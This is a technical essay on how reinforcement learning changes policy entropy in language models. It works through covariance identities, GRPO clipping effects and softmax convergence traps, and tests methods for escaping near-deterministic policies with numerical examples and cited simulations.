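The $+1$ drops out because the probabilities always sum to one. The average log-probability is $-H$, so the sign of the gradient depends on whether $\pi_a$ is above or below $e^{-H}$. In *STARE*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) write the same gradient in terms of surprisal, which is minus log-probability. Raising an action's logit raises entropy if the action's surprisal is above average. With $n$ equally likely actions, the threshold $e^{-H}$ is $1/n$. In the example it is $e^{-0.898}\approx0.41$, and only answer 1 is above it.

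Now let every logit change by a small amount $\Delta z_a$. Adding up the effects gives

$$\Delta H\approx-\sum_a\pi_a\big(\log\pi_a-\mathbb{E}\log\pi\big)\Delta z_a=-\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi_a,\ \Delta z_a\big).$$

Entropy falls if the logits of likely actions rise relative to those of rare ones.

This identity is the core of the account of language models in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Cui and colleagues adapted the proof from a 2025 online article by Jiacai Liu, *How does RL policy entropy converge during iteration?*, and also credit that article with the natural-gradient version. (The Liu who wrote *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* is a different author.) They state the identity for tabular policies, but the derivation above does not depend on what produced the logit changes, so the identity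 also holds for a neural network trained with Adam, as long as the step is small. The tabular assumption becomes necessary only when we replace $\Delta z$ with an expression involving the advantage.

### Substituting the two updates

For a tabular policy, the expected logit change is $\eta\pi_aA_a$ under the ordinary policy gradient and $\eta A_a$ under the natural one. The identity becomes

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\operatorname{Cov}(\log\pi,\ \pi A)\quad\text{(ordinary)},\qquad\Delta H\approx-\eta\operatorname{Cov}(\log\pi,\ A)\quad\text{(natural)}.$$

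(Anyone checking this against Cui and colleagues should know that their main text gives the policy-gradient step a minus sign, a slip that their appendix corrects.)

Here is the calculation for the three answers, with logit and entropy changes in units of $\eta$:

| Answer | Probability | Entropy gradient | Ordinary Δz | Effect on entropy | Natural Δz | Effect on entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
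| 1 (right) | 0.6 | −0.232 | 0.18 | −0.042 | 0.3 | −0.070 |
| 2 (right) | 0.1 | 0.140 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.3 | 0.042 |
| 3 (wrong) | 0.3 | 0.092 | −0.21 | −0.019 | −0.7 | −0.064 |
| Total | | | | −0.057 | | −0.092 |

The natural gradient loses more entropy per step only because its steps are longer. Each step also raises the expected reward by $0.21\eta$, compared with $0.077\eta$ for the ordinary gradient. Per unit of reward gained, the natural gradient loses about 0.44 nats of entropy and the ordinary gradient about 0.73.

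The natural gradient only removes the wrong answer and keeps the right answers at 6:1, which lowers entropy by 0.44 nats per unit of reward. The ordinary gradient lowers entropy by the same 0.44 nats, plus another 0.30 by widening the ratio between the two right answers. So at this point in training, about 60% of the ordinary gradient's entropy loss comes from removing errors and 40% from choosing between equally good answers.

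The natural gradient also has a positive covariance here, so a positive covariance alone does not show that a policy is becoming narrower than its tilted optimum. The relevant quantity is the part of the entropy loss that comes from the extra factor $\pi$.

That part grows later. When the policy is right 99.4% of the time, it loses about 12 nats of entropy per unit of reward gained under the ordinary gradient, and 4.7 under the natural gradient at the same accuracy on its own path. Neither policy has nearly that much entropy left, and there is very little reward left to gain.

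### Four cases

For one action at a time, the sign of the effect depends on the action's probability and its advantage:

| | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Likely action (π above $e^{-H}$) | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Rare action (π below $e^{-H}$) | Entropy rises | Entropy falls |

When people want exploration, they usually think of reinforcing a rare right answer. Penalizing a rare mistake (the bottom right-hand cell) is easier to overlook, but it also lowers entropy. In the example, it accounts for a third of the entropy lost under the ordinary gradient.

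The table describes averaged updates, in which each logit moves according to its own advantage. A single sample moves all the logits at once, so its effect is slightly different. Luo and colleagues show that sampling an action of probability $p$ with advantage $\hat A$ changes entropy at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{d\eta}=-\hat A\,\Phi(p),\qquad\Phi(p)=p(\log p+H)-S_2,\qquad S_2=\sum_b\pi_b^2(\log\pi_b+H).$$

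The first part of $\Phi$ is the effect of the sampled action's own logit, and $S_2$ accounts for the compensating changes in all the logits. Since $S_2$ is the covariance between probability and log-probability, it is positive unless the policy is uniform over its actions. The same four cases apply, but the threshold probability is higher than $e^{-H}$. In the example it is about 0.50 instead of 0.41.

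Sampling answer 1 lowers entropy by $0.040\eta$, sampling answer 2 raises it by $0.071\eta$, and sampling answer 3 lowers it by $0.133\eta$. Weighted by frequency, these effects add up to the same $-0.057\eta$ as before. But 70% of the loss now comes from samples of answer 3, the wrong answer, because each one raises the logit of answer 1 by $0.42\eta$ and that of answer 2 by only $0.07\eta$. Most of the loss seems to come from rewarding the likely answer when the total is divided by logit, but from punishing the wrong answer when it is divided by sample. Both descriptions are correct, so claims about which tokens "cause" entropy loss depend on the division used.

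Luo and colleagues also prove that $\Phi$ averages to zero under the policy. If every sample had an advantage of 1, 60% of samples would be answer 1, and each would lower entropy by $0.134\eta$. The rest would be answers 2 and 3, which would raise it by $0.238\eta$ and $0.190\eta$ respectively, so the average change would be zero.

This undermines the same paper's explanation for entropy collapse. Luo and colleagues argue that common tokens outnumber rare ones in successful responses, so reinforcing every token in those responses concentrates the policy. But each rare token has a larger effect, and their identity shows that the two effects exactly balance if the advantage is unrelated to the token. To first order, entropy falls only if likely tokens also have higher advantages than unlikely ones.

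### Why the covariance is usually positive

With right-or-wrong rewards, the natural-gradient covariance takes an especially readable form. If $p$ is the probability of a right answer, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\log\pi,A)=p(1-p)\Big(\mathbb{E}[\log\pi\mid\text{right}]-\mathbb{E}[\log\pi\mid\text{wrong}]\Big).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is also the rate at which expected reward grows, so the entropy lost per unit of reward is the difference in average log-probability between right and wrong samples. In the example, these averages are −0.77 and −1.20, which gives the 0.44 nats found above.

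The covariance is thus positive if right answers are, on average, individually more probable than wrong ones, as they tend to be in pretrained models. Cui and colleagues attribute the high covariance early in training to good calibration, meaning that the model's confidence in an answer is a fair guide to whether it is right. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) give the same explanation in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* and add that it applies even if every update uses fresh samples.

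Entropy can fall even when the model is usually wrong. Suppose the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and each of 70 wrong answers 1% of the time. The right answer is then 30 times as likely as each wrong one, and entropy falls at 3.4 nats per unit of reward. Problems usually have many possible wrong answers, which helps make the covariance positive even on problems the model mostly fails.

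Training methods that use no correct answers provide some indirect evidence that likely answers are right more often than unlikely ones. Petrenko and colleagues point to work that improves accuracy by rewarding agreement with the model's own majority vote, or by simply minimizing entropy. Both methods make likely answers likelier, which would not improve accuracy unless those answers were right more often. They extend the argument to training with random rewards, where it is less convincing. Random rewards are unrelated to the answers, so the expected covariance is zero and the first-order formula predicts no sharpening. If sharpening happens anyway, something outside the formula, such as clipping or sampling noise, must produce it.

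The covariance is negative when the model is confidently wrong. In the earlier example of a tilted optimum, where the reference policy's most likely answer was wrong, the average log-probability is −1.48 for right answers and −0.51 for wrong ones. Entropy therefore rises at first, by $0.23\eta$ for a natural gradient step and by $0.08\eta$ for an ordinary one. Under the natural gradient, it peaks at 1.01 nats, when the policy is right 64% of the time, and then falls. The covariance can therefore change sign during a single run on one prompt, even if the rewards stay the same.

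Tasks with many good answers and one bad answer that the model often gives should behave the same way. So should a prompt on which the model has a rare but successful strategy, at least until that strategy is no longer rare.

A KL penalty adds a second covariance. It acts like a change in the reward from $r$ to $r-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so for a natural-gradient step

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\operatorname{Cov}(\log\pi,\,r)+\eta\beta\operatorname{Cov}\big(\log\pi,\,\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

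At the start of training, $\pi=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the second term is zero, so the penalty does not slow the initial fall in entropy. Its effect grows as the policy moves away from the reference. At the tilted optimum, the penalized reward is the same for every answer, so the two terms cancel.

### Near-criticality in long responses

Luo and colleagues use the per-sample formula to ask how much one would have to change the updates to stop entropy from falling. Suppose training multiplies the updates from rare tokens in above-average responses by a weight $W$ and leaves all others alone. Let $\Lambda$ be the total entropy loss at $W=1$, and let $\Gamma$ be the entropy gain that those rare tokens contribute. The loss stops at the critical weight

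$$W^*=1+\frac{\Lambda}{\Gamma}.$$

In the three-answer example, only answer 2 gets the extra weight, and $W^*$ is about 9, which is a drastic intervention. For long responses, however, Luo and colleagues find that $W^*-1$ shrinks in proportion to $1/T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, under assumptions about how weakly a response's advantage depends on its individual tokens. They call this near-criticality, meaning that a slight change in the weights is enough to reverse the direction in which entropy changes.

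A variation on the example shows why this is plausible. The response now consists of 100 independent choices, each with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and only one choice affects the reward. At the other 99, the advantage is unrelated to the token, so the entropy effects cancel on average. But rare tokens at those positions still receive the extra weight whenever the response is right, and they contribute to $\Gamma$, which lowers the critical weight from 9 to 1.03.

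At $W=1.03$ the average entropy stays level, but at the choice that affects the outcome it falls almost as fast as before, by $0.0566\eta$ instead of $0.0569\eta$. The compensating entropy all comes from choices that don't affect the outcome. Average entropy could therefore stay level while the policy steadily loses distinct solutions, at least if most tokens matter as little as they do here.

Luo and colleagues describe entropy collapse as a self-reinforcing loop, in which lower entropy makes rare tokens rarer and raises the critical weight. In the three-answer example, the critical weight rises from 9 at the start to about 33 when the policy is 99.4% accurate, which makes the collapse harder to reverse. But the collapse doesn't accelerate. The entropy loss per step falls by a factor of 70 over the same period, or by a factor of 12 with GRPO's standardized advantages.

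### Shared weights

For a policy with any parameters $\theta$, the change in entropy is the learning rate times the dot product of two gradients, that of expected reward and that of entropy. Petrenko and colleagues write this out as

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{a,a'\sim\pi}\big[A(a)\,L(a')\,u(a)^\top u(a')\big],$$

where $L(a)=\log\pi_a-\mathbb{E}\log\pi$ and $u(a)=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_a$ is the score function, the direction in parameter space that makes $a$ more likely. The dot product $u(a)^\top u(a')$ measures how far an update that favours one action also favours another. For a tabular softmax it equals $\mathbf 1[a=a']-\pi_a-\pi_{a'}+\sum_b\pi_b^2$, and the whole expression reduces to the ordinary-gradient covariance.

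Petrenko and colleagues also derive the simple form by a shortcut that assumes the score functions of different actions are orthogonal. This assumption cannot hold exactly, because the scores average to zero under the policy, and if they were mutually orthogonal, each would have to be zero. Their separate tabular proof doesn't need the assumption and is sound.

Shared weights can change the sign of the entropy change. Suppose the policy in the three-answer example had a single parameter that raises logit 2 and lowers logit 3 by the same amount. The gradient of the expected reward with respect to this parameter is $0.03+0.21=0.24$, so the logits change by 0, $0.24\eta$ and $-0.24\eta$. Entropy then rises by $0.012\eta$, although the probabilities and advantages are the same as before and the tabular formula predicts a fall. This policy is artificial, but the general formula does not rule out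 similar cases in a large network.

If each whole response is treated as one action, the tabular formula is not even approximately right for long outputs. When responses have 50 nats of entropy, a typical one has a probability of around $e^{-50}$, or $2\times10^{-22}$. Its expected logit update would be scaled by that number, so the policy would learn practically nothing. Real models do learn, because responses share tokens, contexts and weights. The covariance between log-probability and advantage may still predict whether entropy rises or falls at the response level, but the tabular theorem doesn't guarantee it.

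### Step size

In the three-answer example, the first-order formula is accurate for small steps but underestimates the entropy loss for large ones. At $\eta=0.1$ the error is about 2%. At $\eta=1$ the formula predicts a loss of 0.057 nats, while the averaged update lowers entropy by 0.069. If the policy takes a full step after each sample, the average loss is 0.075, because noise in the updates lowers entropy a little further.

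The first-order formula predicts no entropy change when a model is equally likely to give a right and a wrong answer. Log-probability is then constant, so the covariance is zero whatever the advantages. But entropy is at its maximum, so any step towards the right answer lowers it. The formula misses this first decrease, although it captures the decline from the next step onwards.

### Samples from an older policy

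The derivation assumes that the policy being updated also generated the samples. In practice, training often takes several steps on one batch to save time. GRPO's probability ratios correct for this on average, but its clipping then discards some of the updates.

Clipping at the upper limit removes many updates that would raise entropy but hardly any that reinforce near-certain tokens. With the usual limit of 0.2, a token of probability 0.01 stops receiving positive updates once its probability passes 0.012. A token that starts above about 0.83 can never reach the limit, because a 20% increase would take its probability above 1.

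Petrenko and colleagues prove that if every probability ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2, the entropy in each context also stays between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Clipping does not guarantee that condition, although they present the result as a bound on clipped training. A ratio can still overshoot the range, and clipping does not act on tokens that were not sampled. Even where the bound holds, entropy could fall by 99% over 20 batches.

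Numerical precision can also affect entropy. Common training software rounds log-probabilities to 16 bits before computing the ratios. Petrenko and colleagues show that this biases the ratios upwards, so tokens reach the upper limit too early and the lower limit too late. The average bias looks too small to matter much (about 0.03% for log-probabilities between −8 and −16), although individual rounding errors are much larger. Rounding changed the clipping of fewer than 0.1% of tokens. Yet when they removed the rounding and also switched to a more precise number format for training, entropy in one setup went from collapsing to rising quickly, which nothing in the covariance formula would predict.

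### A fixed distribution of contexts

For a whole response, Cui and colleagues average the entropy change over the contexts that the current policy visits. Training also changes how often the policy visits them, which the average leaves out. The full change in response entropy is

$$\Delta H_{\text{response}}\approx\sum_hP(h)\,\Delta H(h)+\sum_h\Delta P(h)\,H(h),$$

where $P(h)$ is the probability of reaching context $h$. The covariance gives only the first sum.

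The second can be larger. In the earlier example, the model chooses its first token from two equally likely options, one leading to a fixed ending and the other to one more choice between two equally likely options. Its responses have 1.04 nats of entropy. If training raises the probability of the option that leads to another choice from 0.5 to 0.6, the entropy of the first token falls from 0.69 to 0.67 nats, but the entropy of the responses rises to 1.09 nats because the model reaches the second choice more often. Conversely, a model that learns to avoid open-ended approaches loses response entropy even if its next-token distribution stays the same in every context after the first choice.

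## Convergence theorems: slow escape from near-deterministic policies

A policy that has lost nearly all its entropy may have settled on the wrong action. Several theorems about tabular softmax policies address whether gradient ascent can still correct this and how long that takes. Most assume exact gradients, which average over all possible samples, so the slowness they establish is not caused by sampling noise.

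### Convergence and its rate

Agarwal and colleagues prove that gradient ascent converges to the maximum expected reward from any starting logits, as long as the steps are small and every state has a positive probability of being the starting state in training. This is not obvious, because the gradient is close to zero at every near-deterministic policy, good or bad. They first show that the expected reward never falls, so it must approach a limit, and then that no action can have a positive advantage in that limit.

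The theorem gives no rate, and Agarwal and colleagues conjectured that convergence could be exponentially slow. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* supplies a rate. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.4, the policy's expected reward after $t$ steps falls short of the best reward by at most

$$\frac{1}{c^2t},$$

where $c$ is the lowest probability that the best action has at any point in training. The shortfall cannot shrink faster than $1/t$ either. For large $t$ it is at least $\Delta^2/(6t)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best and second-best rewards.

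The bound is weak when $c$ is small. If the best action's probability dips to 0.001, the constant $1/c^2$ is a million. If the policy starts out uniform over $K$ actions, that probability never falls below $1/K$, so the bound is $5K^2/t$. For ten actions, this is $500/t$, but for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens the bound is vacuous until $t$ passes 50 billion.

### The trap

The same paper gives an example with three actions, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If the policy starts with probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, it is close to optimal after 100 iterations. With the first two probabilities swapped, it needs more than 7,000 iterations to move away from the second-best action.

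The variables $u_a=e^{-z_a}$, which gave the ordinary gradient's path for the three answers, also work here. Both $u_1u_2u_3$ and $0.8u_1-0.9u_2+0.1u_3$ stay constant, and together they determine the path from the bad start. The iteration counts below are approximate and assume small steps.

| Iterations | Action 1 (reward 1.0) | Action 2 (reward 0.9) | Action 3 (reward 0.1) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
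| 0 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.940 | 0.149 |
| 100 | 0.012 | 0.957 | 0.031 | 0.877 |
| 2,000 | 0.004 | 0.995 | 0.001 | 0.900 |
| 6,100 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.0005 | 0.901 |
| 7,600 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.949 |

In the first 100 iterations, the worst action loses almost all of its probability, but nearly all of it goes to action 2. The probability of action 1 then falls by two thirds and takes 6,000 iterations to return to its initial value.

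After 100 iterations, action 1 has an advantage of 0.123 and action 2 an advantage of only 0.023. But each logit rises at a rate of $\pi_aA_a$, which is 0.0015 for action 1 and 0.022 for action 2. Action 1's logit rises slowly because its probability is low. Action 2's logit rises only because the policy still picks action 3 about 3% of the time, which lowers the average reward to 0.877, below the 0.9 that action 2 earns. Without action 3, the average would be slightly above 0.9 and action 2's advantage would be negative.

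Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this self-trapping. Near the corner, action 1 gains on action 2 only if

$$\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_3}\ge\frac{r_2-r_3}{2(r_1-r_2)},$$

which is 4 in this example. The ratio is 0.4 after 100 iterations and reaches 4 after about 2,000. By then action 1 is at its rarest.

### How long escape takes

With only two actions there is no trap, since nothing is worse than the inferior one, but escape is still slow. The log-odds of the better action grow at the rate $2\Delta\pi_1\pi_2$. From a small probability $\pi_1$, the time until both actions are equally likely is therefore about

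$$\frac{1}{2\Delta\pi_1}.$$

If the better action starts at 1% and is better by 0.1, the exact figure is 541 time units. If it starts at one in a million, escape takes about 5 million. Each extra unit of distance between the logits multiplies the time by roughly $e$. (Under the natural gradient the time would be proportional to the distance itself, and the 541 would be 46.)

Mei, Xiao and colleagues prove in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax* that this also happens with more than two actions. For any problem with a single decision and learning rates up to 1, some starting policy needs at least $C/(\Delta\,\pi(a^*))$ steps to escape, where $a^*$ is the best action and $C$ is a constant. They also ran 20 simulations with six actions, random rewards and random starting policies. In some runs, the policy was still close to always choosing an inferior action after 30,000 steps, and convergence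 took orders of magnitude longer than in the others. Larger learning rates and normalized gradients didn't work well as fixes. The most extreme run is in the appendix of *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, where a policy with five actions spent about 8 million iterations close to always choosing an inferior one.

Escape from the trap takes longer when the reward gap $\Delta$ is small. Mei and Osband simulated rewards of 1, $1-\Delta$ and 0, starting with 94% probability on the second action, and found that the escape time grows faster than $1/\Delta$. The constants of the path imply growth of about $1/\Delta^2$, which gives an escape time of roughly 5 million time units at $\Delta=0.01$. One factor of $1/\Delta$ comes from the best action's small advantage, and the other comes from its probability, which the trap reduces to a minimum proportional to $\Delta$.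 This growth is slower than exponential in $1/\Delta$, although Mei and Osband describe their result as consistent with a known exponential lower bound.

A change in rewards can also leave a policy nearly always choosing the wrong action. In *Beyond the Policy Gradient Theorem for Efficient Policy Updates in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2022) consider a two-action policy trained for $n$ updates before the rewards are reversed. They prove that the policy needs at least $n$ more updates to return to where it started, because the size of the gradient depends only on the current policy. Their alternative raises the log-probability of whichever action currently has the highest value, and needs at most $2+\tfrac1\eta\log(1+2\eta n)$ updates, or 78 for $n=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.1$. However, the algorithm must know which action is best, and they class the method as incompatible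 with sampled updates.

### Chains of decisions

The exponential bound is due to Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, and it needs many states. They use a discount factor $\gamma$, so a reward that arrives $k$ steps later counts only $\gamma^k$ as much, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly how many steps ahead matter. They construct a problem with $|S|$ states and at most three actions in each, in which gradient ascent needs at least

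$$\frac{c_1}{\eta}\,|S|^{2^{c_2/(1-\gamma)}}$$

iterations to bring the average shortfall down to 0.07. Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are positive constants. The gradients are exact and the policy starts out uniform, so neither sampling noise nor a bad start is to blame. For a fixed horizon the bound is only a power of the number of states, but the exponent itself grows exponentially with the horizon.

The states form a chain. In each state, a safe action gives an immediate reward of about 0.5. The best action gives no immediate reward but leads to an earlier part of the chain, where a good policy could collect nearly 1. Until the policy has learned to act well there, the best action looks worse than the safe one and its logit keeps falling. By the time it becomes the better choice, the policy rarely takes it. Li and colleagues prove that with every two states along the chain, the learning time is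 raised to at least the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, 1,000 steps would become 32,000, then 5.6 million, then 13 billion.

A mild version of this problem arises when a language model has an unusual approach that works only if the model carries out the later steps well. However, the model doesn't start from a uniform policy, and its tasks weren't designed to be as hard as possible for gradient ascent.

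### Groups with equal rewards

Real training has to find the better action by sampling. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 99% of the time and the right one 1% of the time. A GRPO group of eight responses contains the right answer with probability $1-0.99^8$, or about 8%. In the other 92% of groups all rewards are equal, so the reward term contributes nothing.

When the right answer appears once among the eight, dividing by the standard deviation raises its advantage from 0.875 to 2.65. For a rare answer of probability $\pi$, the average push is about $2.65\pi$, compared with $\pi$ for the ordinary gradient. This is only a constant-factor gain, so the escape time is still inversely proportional to $\pi$. In very large groups, the standardized push would be about $\sqrt\pi$, which shrinks much more slowly as $\pi$ falls.

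The signal also disappears when every response is right. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, 2021) proves that the expected gradient is zero whenever all the actions the policy takes have equal reward, however the probability is divided among them. So if training has reduced the probability of one of two right answers to 1% and then eliminated the errors, the expected reward gradient will not restore it. A KL penalty or an entropy bonus still could, because neither depends on differences in reward.

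### Four ways out

Researchers have tried to speed up escape by changing different parts of the method. The table shows how each change affects the three-action policy after 100 iterations, when the policy assigns action 2 a probability of 96%. The last three columns give average rates of change in the logits. In the final column, the sign matters more than the size because each method can use its own learning rate.

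| Method | What it changes | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 1 relative to action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | | 0.0015 | 0.0224 | −0.0209 |
| Escort transform, p = 4 | The map from parameters to probabilities | 0.0136 | 0.0229 | −0.0093 |
| Escort transform, p = 2 | The same | 0.1235 | 0.0235 | 0.1000 |
| Entropy bonus, τ = 0.2 | The objective | 0.0118 | −0.0080 | 0.0198 |
| Alternate estimator | The estimate from each sample | 0.0015 | 0.0224 | −0.0209 |
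| Delightful gradient, temperature 0 | The weight of each sample | 0.0012 | −0.0005 | 0.0017 |
| Delightful gradient, temperature 1 | The same | 0.0008 | 0.0010 | −0.0002 |

Mei and colleagues replace the softmax with the escort transform, $\pi_a=|\theta_a|^p/\sum_b|\theta_b|^p$. The factor $\pi_a$ in the gradient then becomes $\pi_a^{1-1/p}$, which shrinks more slowly as an action becomes rare. Their convergence bound improves from $1/c^2$ to $1/c^{2-2/p}$, but gains a factor $K^{1/p}$ that grows with the number of actions.

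In terms of logits, the escort gradient is $\dot z_a=\pi_a^{1-2/p}A_a$ with the step size they use for the continuous flow. At $p=2$ this is the natural gradient, so the probabilities of equally good answers would keep their ratio. As $p$ grows, it approaches the ordinary gradient. In their tests, the escort transform avoided the softmax's plateaus on a grid world with distracting lower-reward goals and on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Those networks were trained from scratch, whereas a language model would need a new output layer on top of weights trained for a softmax.

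An entropy bonus keeps the softmax and adds $\tau$ times the entropy to the objective. An action of probability $\pi$ then receives an extra $-\tau\log\pi$. At $\tau=0.2$, this is 0.88 for action 1 in the table and only 0.01 for action 2, which is enough to make the advantage of action 2 negative. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* proves that the shortfall in this new objective shrinks exponentially with time. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) extends the result to a wider range of step sizes. However, the speed still depends on the lowest probability of any action during training, and the policy does not converge to the optimal one. In the three-action example it would end at 62%, 37% and 1%. One can switch the bonus off once the best action leads, but this requires knowing when it does.

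The bonus also rewards every rare token, including the thousands that would make no sense in a given context. A KL penalty favours only actions that have become rarer than in the reference policy, so it gives no initial help to a good action that was rare from the start. Entropy bonuses don't always help in practice. Garg and colleagues tried one on two control tasks in which the left and right actions swapped halfway through training, and it did not seem to improve the ordinary gradient.

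Garg and colleagues propose an alternate estimator that changes only the logit of the sampled action, by $\eta(R-b)$, where $R$ is the reward and $b$ is the baseline. The ordinary update changes every logit, but the two updates have the same average if $b$ is the policy's average reward. When the policy is nearly deterministic, it samples the same action almost every time, and the ordinary update is almost zero. Under the alternate update, noise in the reward still moves the dominant logit up and down at random, and a baseline that is too high pushes it down. Garg and colleagues tested this on a policy that started with a logit of 10 on a worthless action and zero on the others. With noisy rewards, the policy trained with the alternate estimator reached the best action within 1,000 steps, while policies trained with the ordinary estimator or the exact gradient did not improve. Without noise,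 every method failed. A baseline that is too low makes the alternate estimator worse than the ordinary one.

This would not transfer directly to GRPO with a consistent grader. If all eight responses get the same reward, the group average equals that reward, so $R-b$ is zero and the alternate update vanishes too.

The most recent proposal, Delightful Policy Gradient, multiplies each sample's update by a weight between 0 and 1, $\sigma(A_a\ell_a/\eta_T)$. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\ell_a=-\log\pi_a$ is the surprisal and $\eta_T$ is a temperature. Rare mistakes get very little weight. At temperature zero, all samples with negative advantage drop out, so action 3 can no longer prop up action 2. For that limit, Mei and Osband prove that near a corner $j$ the policy either makes the best action as likely as $j$ or leaves the neighbourhood within

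$$\frac{4K}{\Delta_{1j}\,\varepsilon_0}\log\frac{\pi_0(j)}{\pi_0(1)},\qquad\varepsilon_0=1-\pi_0(j),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and $\Delta_{1j}$ is the reward gap between the best action and $j$. The theorem also requires that the best action hold at least $1/K$ of the probability outside the corner.

They present this as logarithmic escape, but $\varepsilon_0$ is tiny near a corner. In the two-action example above, the formula gives about 37,000 time units, while the ordinary gradient takes 541. The method removes the harm done by worse actions but not the harm done by the best action's own low probability. Their simulations fit this reading, since escape time grew nearly in proportion to $1/\Delta$ rather than faster.

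The gain is even smaller with right-or-wrong rewards. If $p$ is the probability of a right answer, the zero-temperature update is exactly $1-p$ times the ordinary one. A tabular policy would therefore follow the same path as under the ordinary update, but more slowly, and lose the same diversity. At higher temperatures, rarer right answers get somewhat more weight than common ones, but never more than twice as much.

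The method can fail when states share parameters. Mei and Osband consider two equally likely states in which a single parameter sets the probability $q$ of a risky action. The action earns 10 in one state and −100 in the other, and the alternative always earns 0, so the best choice is $q=0$. The ordinary gradient converges to $q=0$, but the zero-temperature version discards the samples that earned −100 and settles at $q=1/11$, where the expected reward is about −4.

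The Delightful gradient nevertheless did well in a neural network. Mei and Osband trained a digit classifier for up to 10,000 steps to give one wrong answer to every image, then used reinforcement learning to correct it. The final error grew with the length of the bad training under the ordinary gradient but stayed flat under the Delightful gradient. Because every wrong digit earned zero, no action was worse than the dominant one. The trap that the theorem rules out was therefore absent, and the improvement must have some other cause.

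### From tables to language models

The same reasoning applies to whole responses under a right-or-wrong grader. A dominant wrong response can never have a positive advantage, because nothing scores below it. Only their low probability slows the growth of right responses. Individual tokens, however, can have expected rewards between 0 and 1. Suppose three ways of beginning a solution lead to a right answer 100%, 90% and 10% of the time. These are the values in the three-action example, so a model could get stuck on the second-best opening even though every complete response earns 0 or 1.

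The convergence theorem doesn't quite cover this case. It requires training to begin in every state, which for a language model would mean starting from every partial response. In practice training begins at prompts, so the model seldom reaches contexts that follow a rare token. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether convergence holds without the requirement. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* gives a counterexample, but its policy never visits the neglected state, whereas a softmax model gives every partial response some probability.

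Shared weights matter more, because updates from other responses and prompts also raise or lower the logits of a rare action. The theorems show that the softmax gradient alone can keep a policy at an inferior action for a very long time, but they cannot be used to predict how long a particular model would stay there.

The reward curve would not show it either. Between iterations 2,000 and 6,100 of the three-action example, the expected reward rises by about 0.001, so anyone who stopped the run in that interval would probably conclude that it had converged.

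## Simulations with several equally correct answers

According to the derivations, training narrows a policy even among answers with the same reward. Simulations can test this directly by giving several answers exactly the same reward, so that differences in reward cannot explain which answers remain likely. Simulations also include the randomness of sampling, which the derivations average out.

### Three correct tokens

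Lochab and colleagues used GRPO without a KL penalty to train a softmax policy with a separate logit for each of 20 tokens, three of them correct. They tried three starting profiles for the correct tokens and ran each for 300 steps with five random seeds. The table gives the entropy of the split among the correct tokens as a percentage of its maximum, log 3. The last column is calculated for a tilted policy, which would keep the starting ratios.

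| Starting ratio | Starting shares | Winner in five runs | Final entropy | Entropy if tilted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | 57%, 29%, 14% | First token, 5 times | 16% | 87% |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | 41%, 32%, 27% | First token, 5 times | 32% | 99% |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 33% each | First token 3 times, the others once each | Collapsed in every run | 100% |

In the two uneven profiles, the final entropies correspond to the leading correct token holding roughly 96% and 91% of the probability assigned to correct tokens. The log-ratio between the leading token and the other correct tokens rose throughout training. The total probability of a correct token stayed high, so accuracy did not reflect the decline in entropy.

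With the even start, the three tokens were equally likely and equally good, so they received equal expected updates. The expected gradient would have kept their probabilities equal, so sampling must have made them diverge.

### Preference and luck

The advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so in a tabular policy each token's logit changes by its advantage times its count in the group. A token that does not appear keeps its logit. The log-ratio of two correct answers with counts $N_1$ and $N_2$ and a shared advantage $A^+$ therefore changes in proportion to $A^+(N_1-N_2)$.

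Suppose the two answers have probabilities of 0.35 and 0.25, and each group contains eight samples. The difference in counts averages 0.8, but its standard deviation is 2.2, and the less likely answer comes up more often in 27% of groups. The average effect grows in proportion to the number of groups, while the random part grows only with the square root. If the probabilities and the advantage stayed constant, the average effect would exceed the random part after about seven groups, or after about 750 if the probabilities were 0.305 and 0.295. Chance therefore mostly determines which answer wins when the two are nearly tied, while an answer with a clear lead usually wins because of the average effect.

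The results from the 1.5:1.2:1 start show that the preference is real. If only sampling luck were involved, each token's expected share would stay constant. A token with a 41% share would then win about 41% of the time, and its chance of winning five times out of five would be about 1%.

Lochab and colleagues compare their mechanism to a Pólya urn, in which one draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. The comparison captures only the role of chance, because the expected share of each colour in such an urn never changes, and the shares settle at a random mixture instead of one colour's share going to 100%.

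The gradient also amplifies any gap in probability that luck creates between correct tokens. Suppose 20 tokens, three of them correct, start equally likely, except that one correct token is 1% likelier than the other two. Under exact gradient flow, that token is six times as likely as either of the other two by the time the policy is 99% accurate. Later batches can easily reverse an early lead, so Lochab and colleagues overstate the first batch's influence when they say that GRPO amplifies whichever token was over-represented in it.

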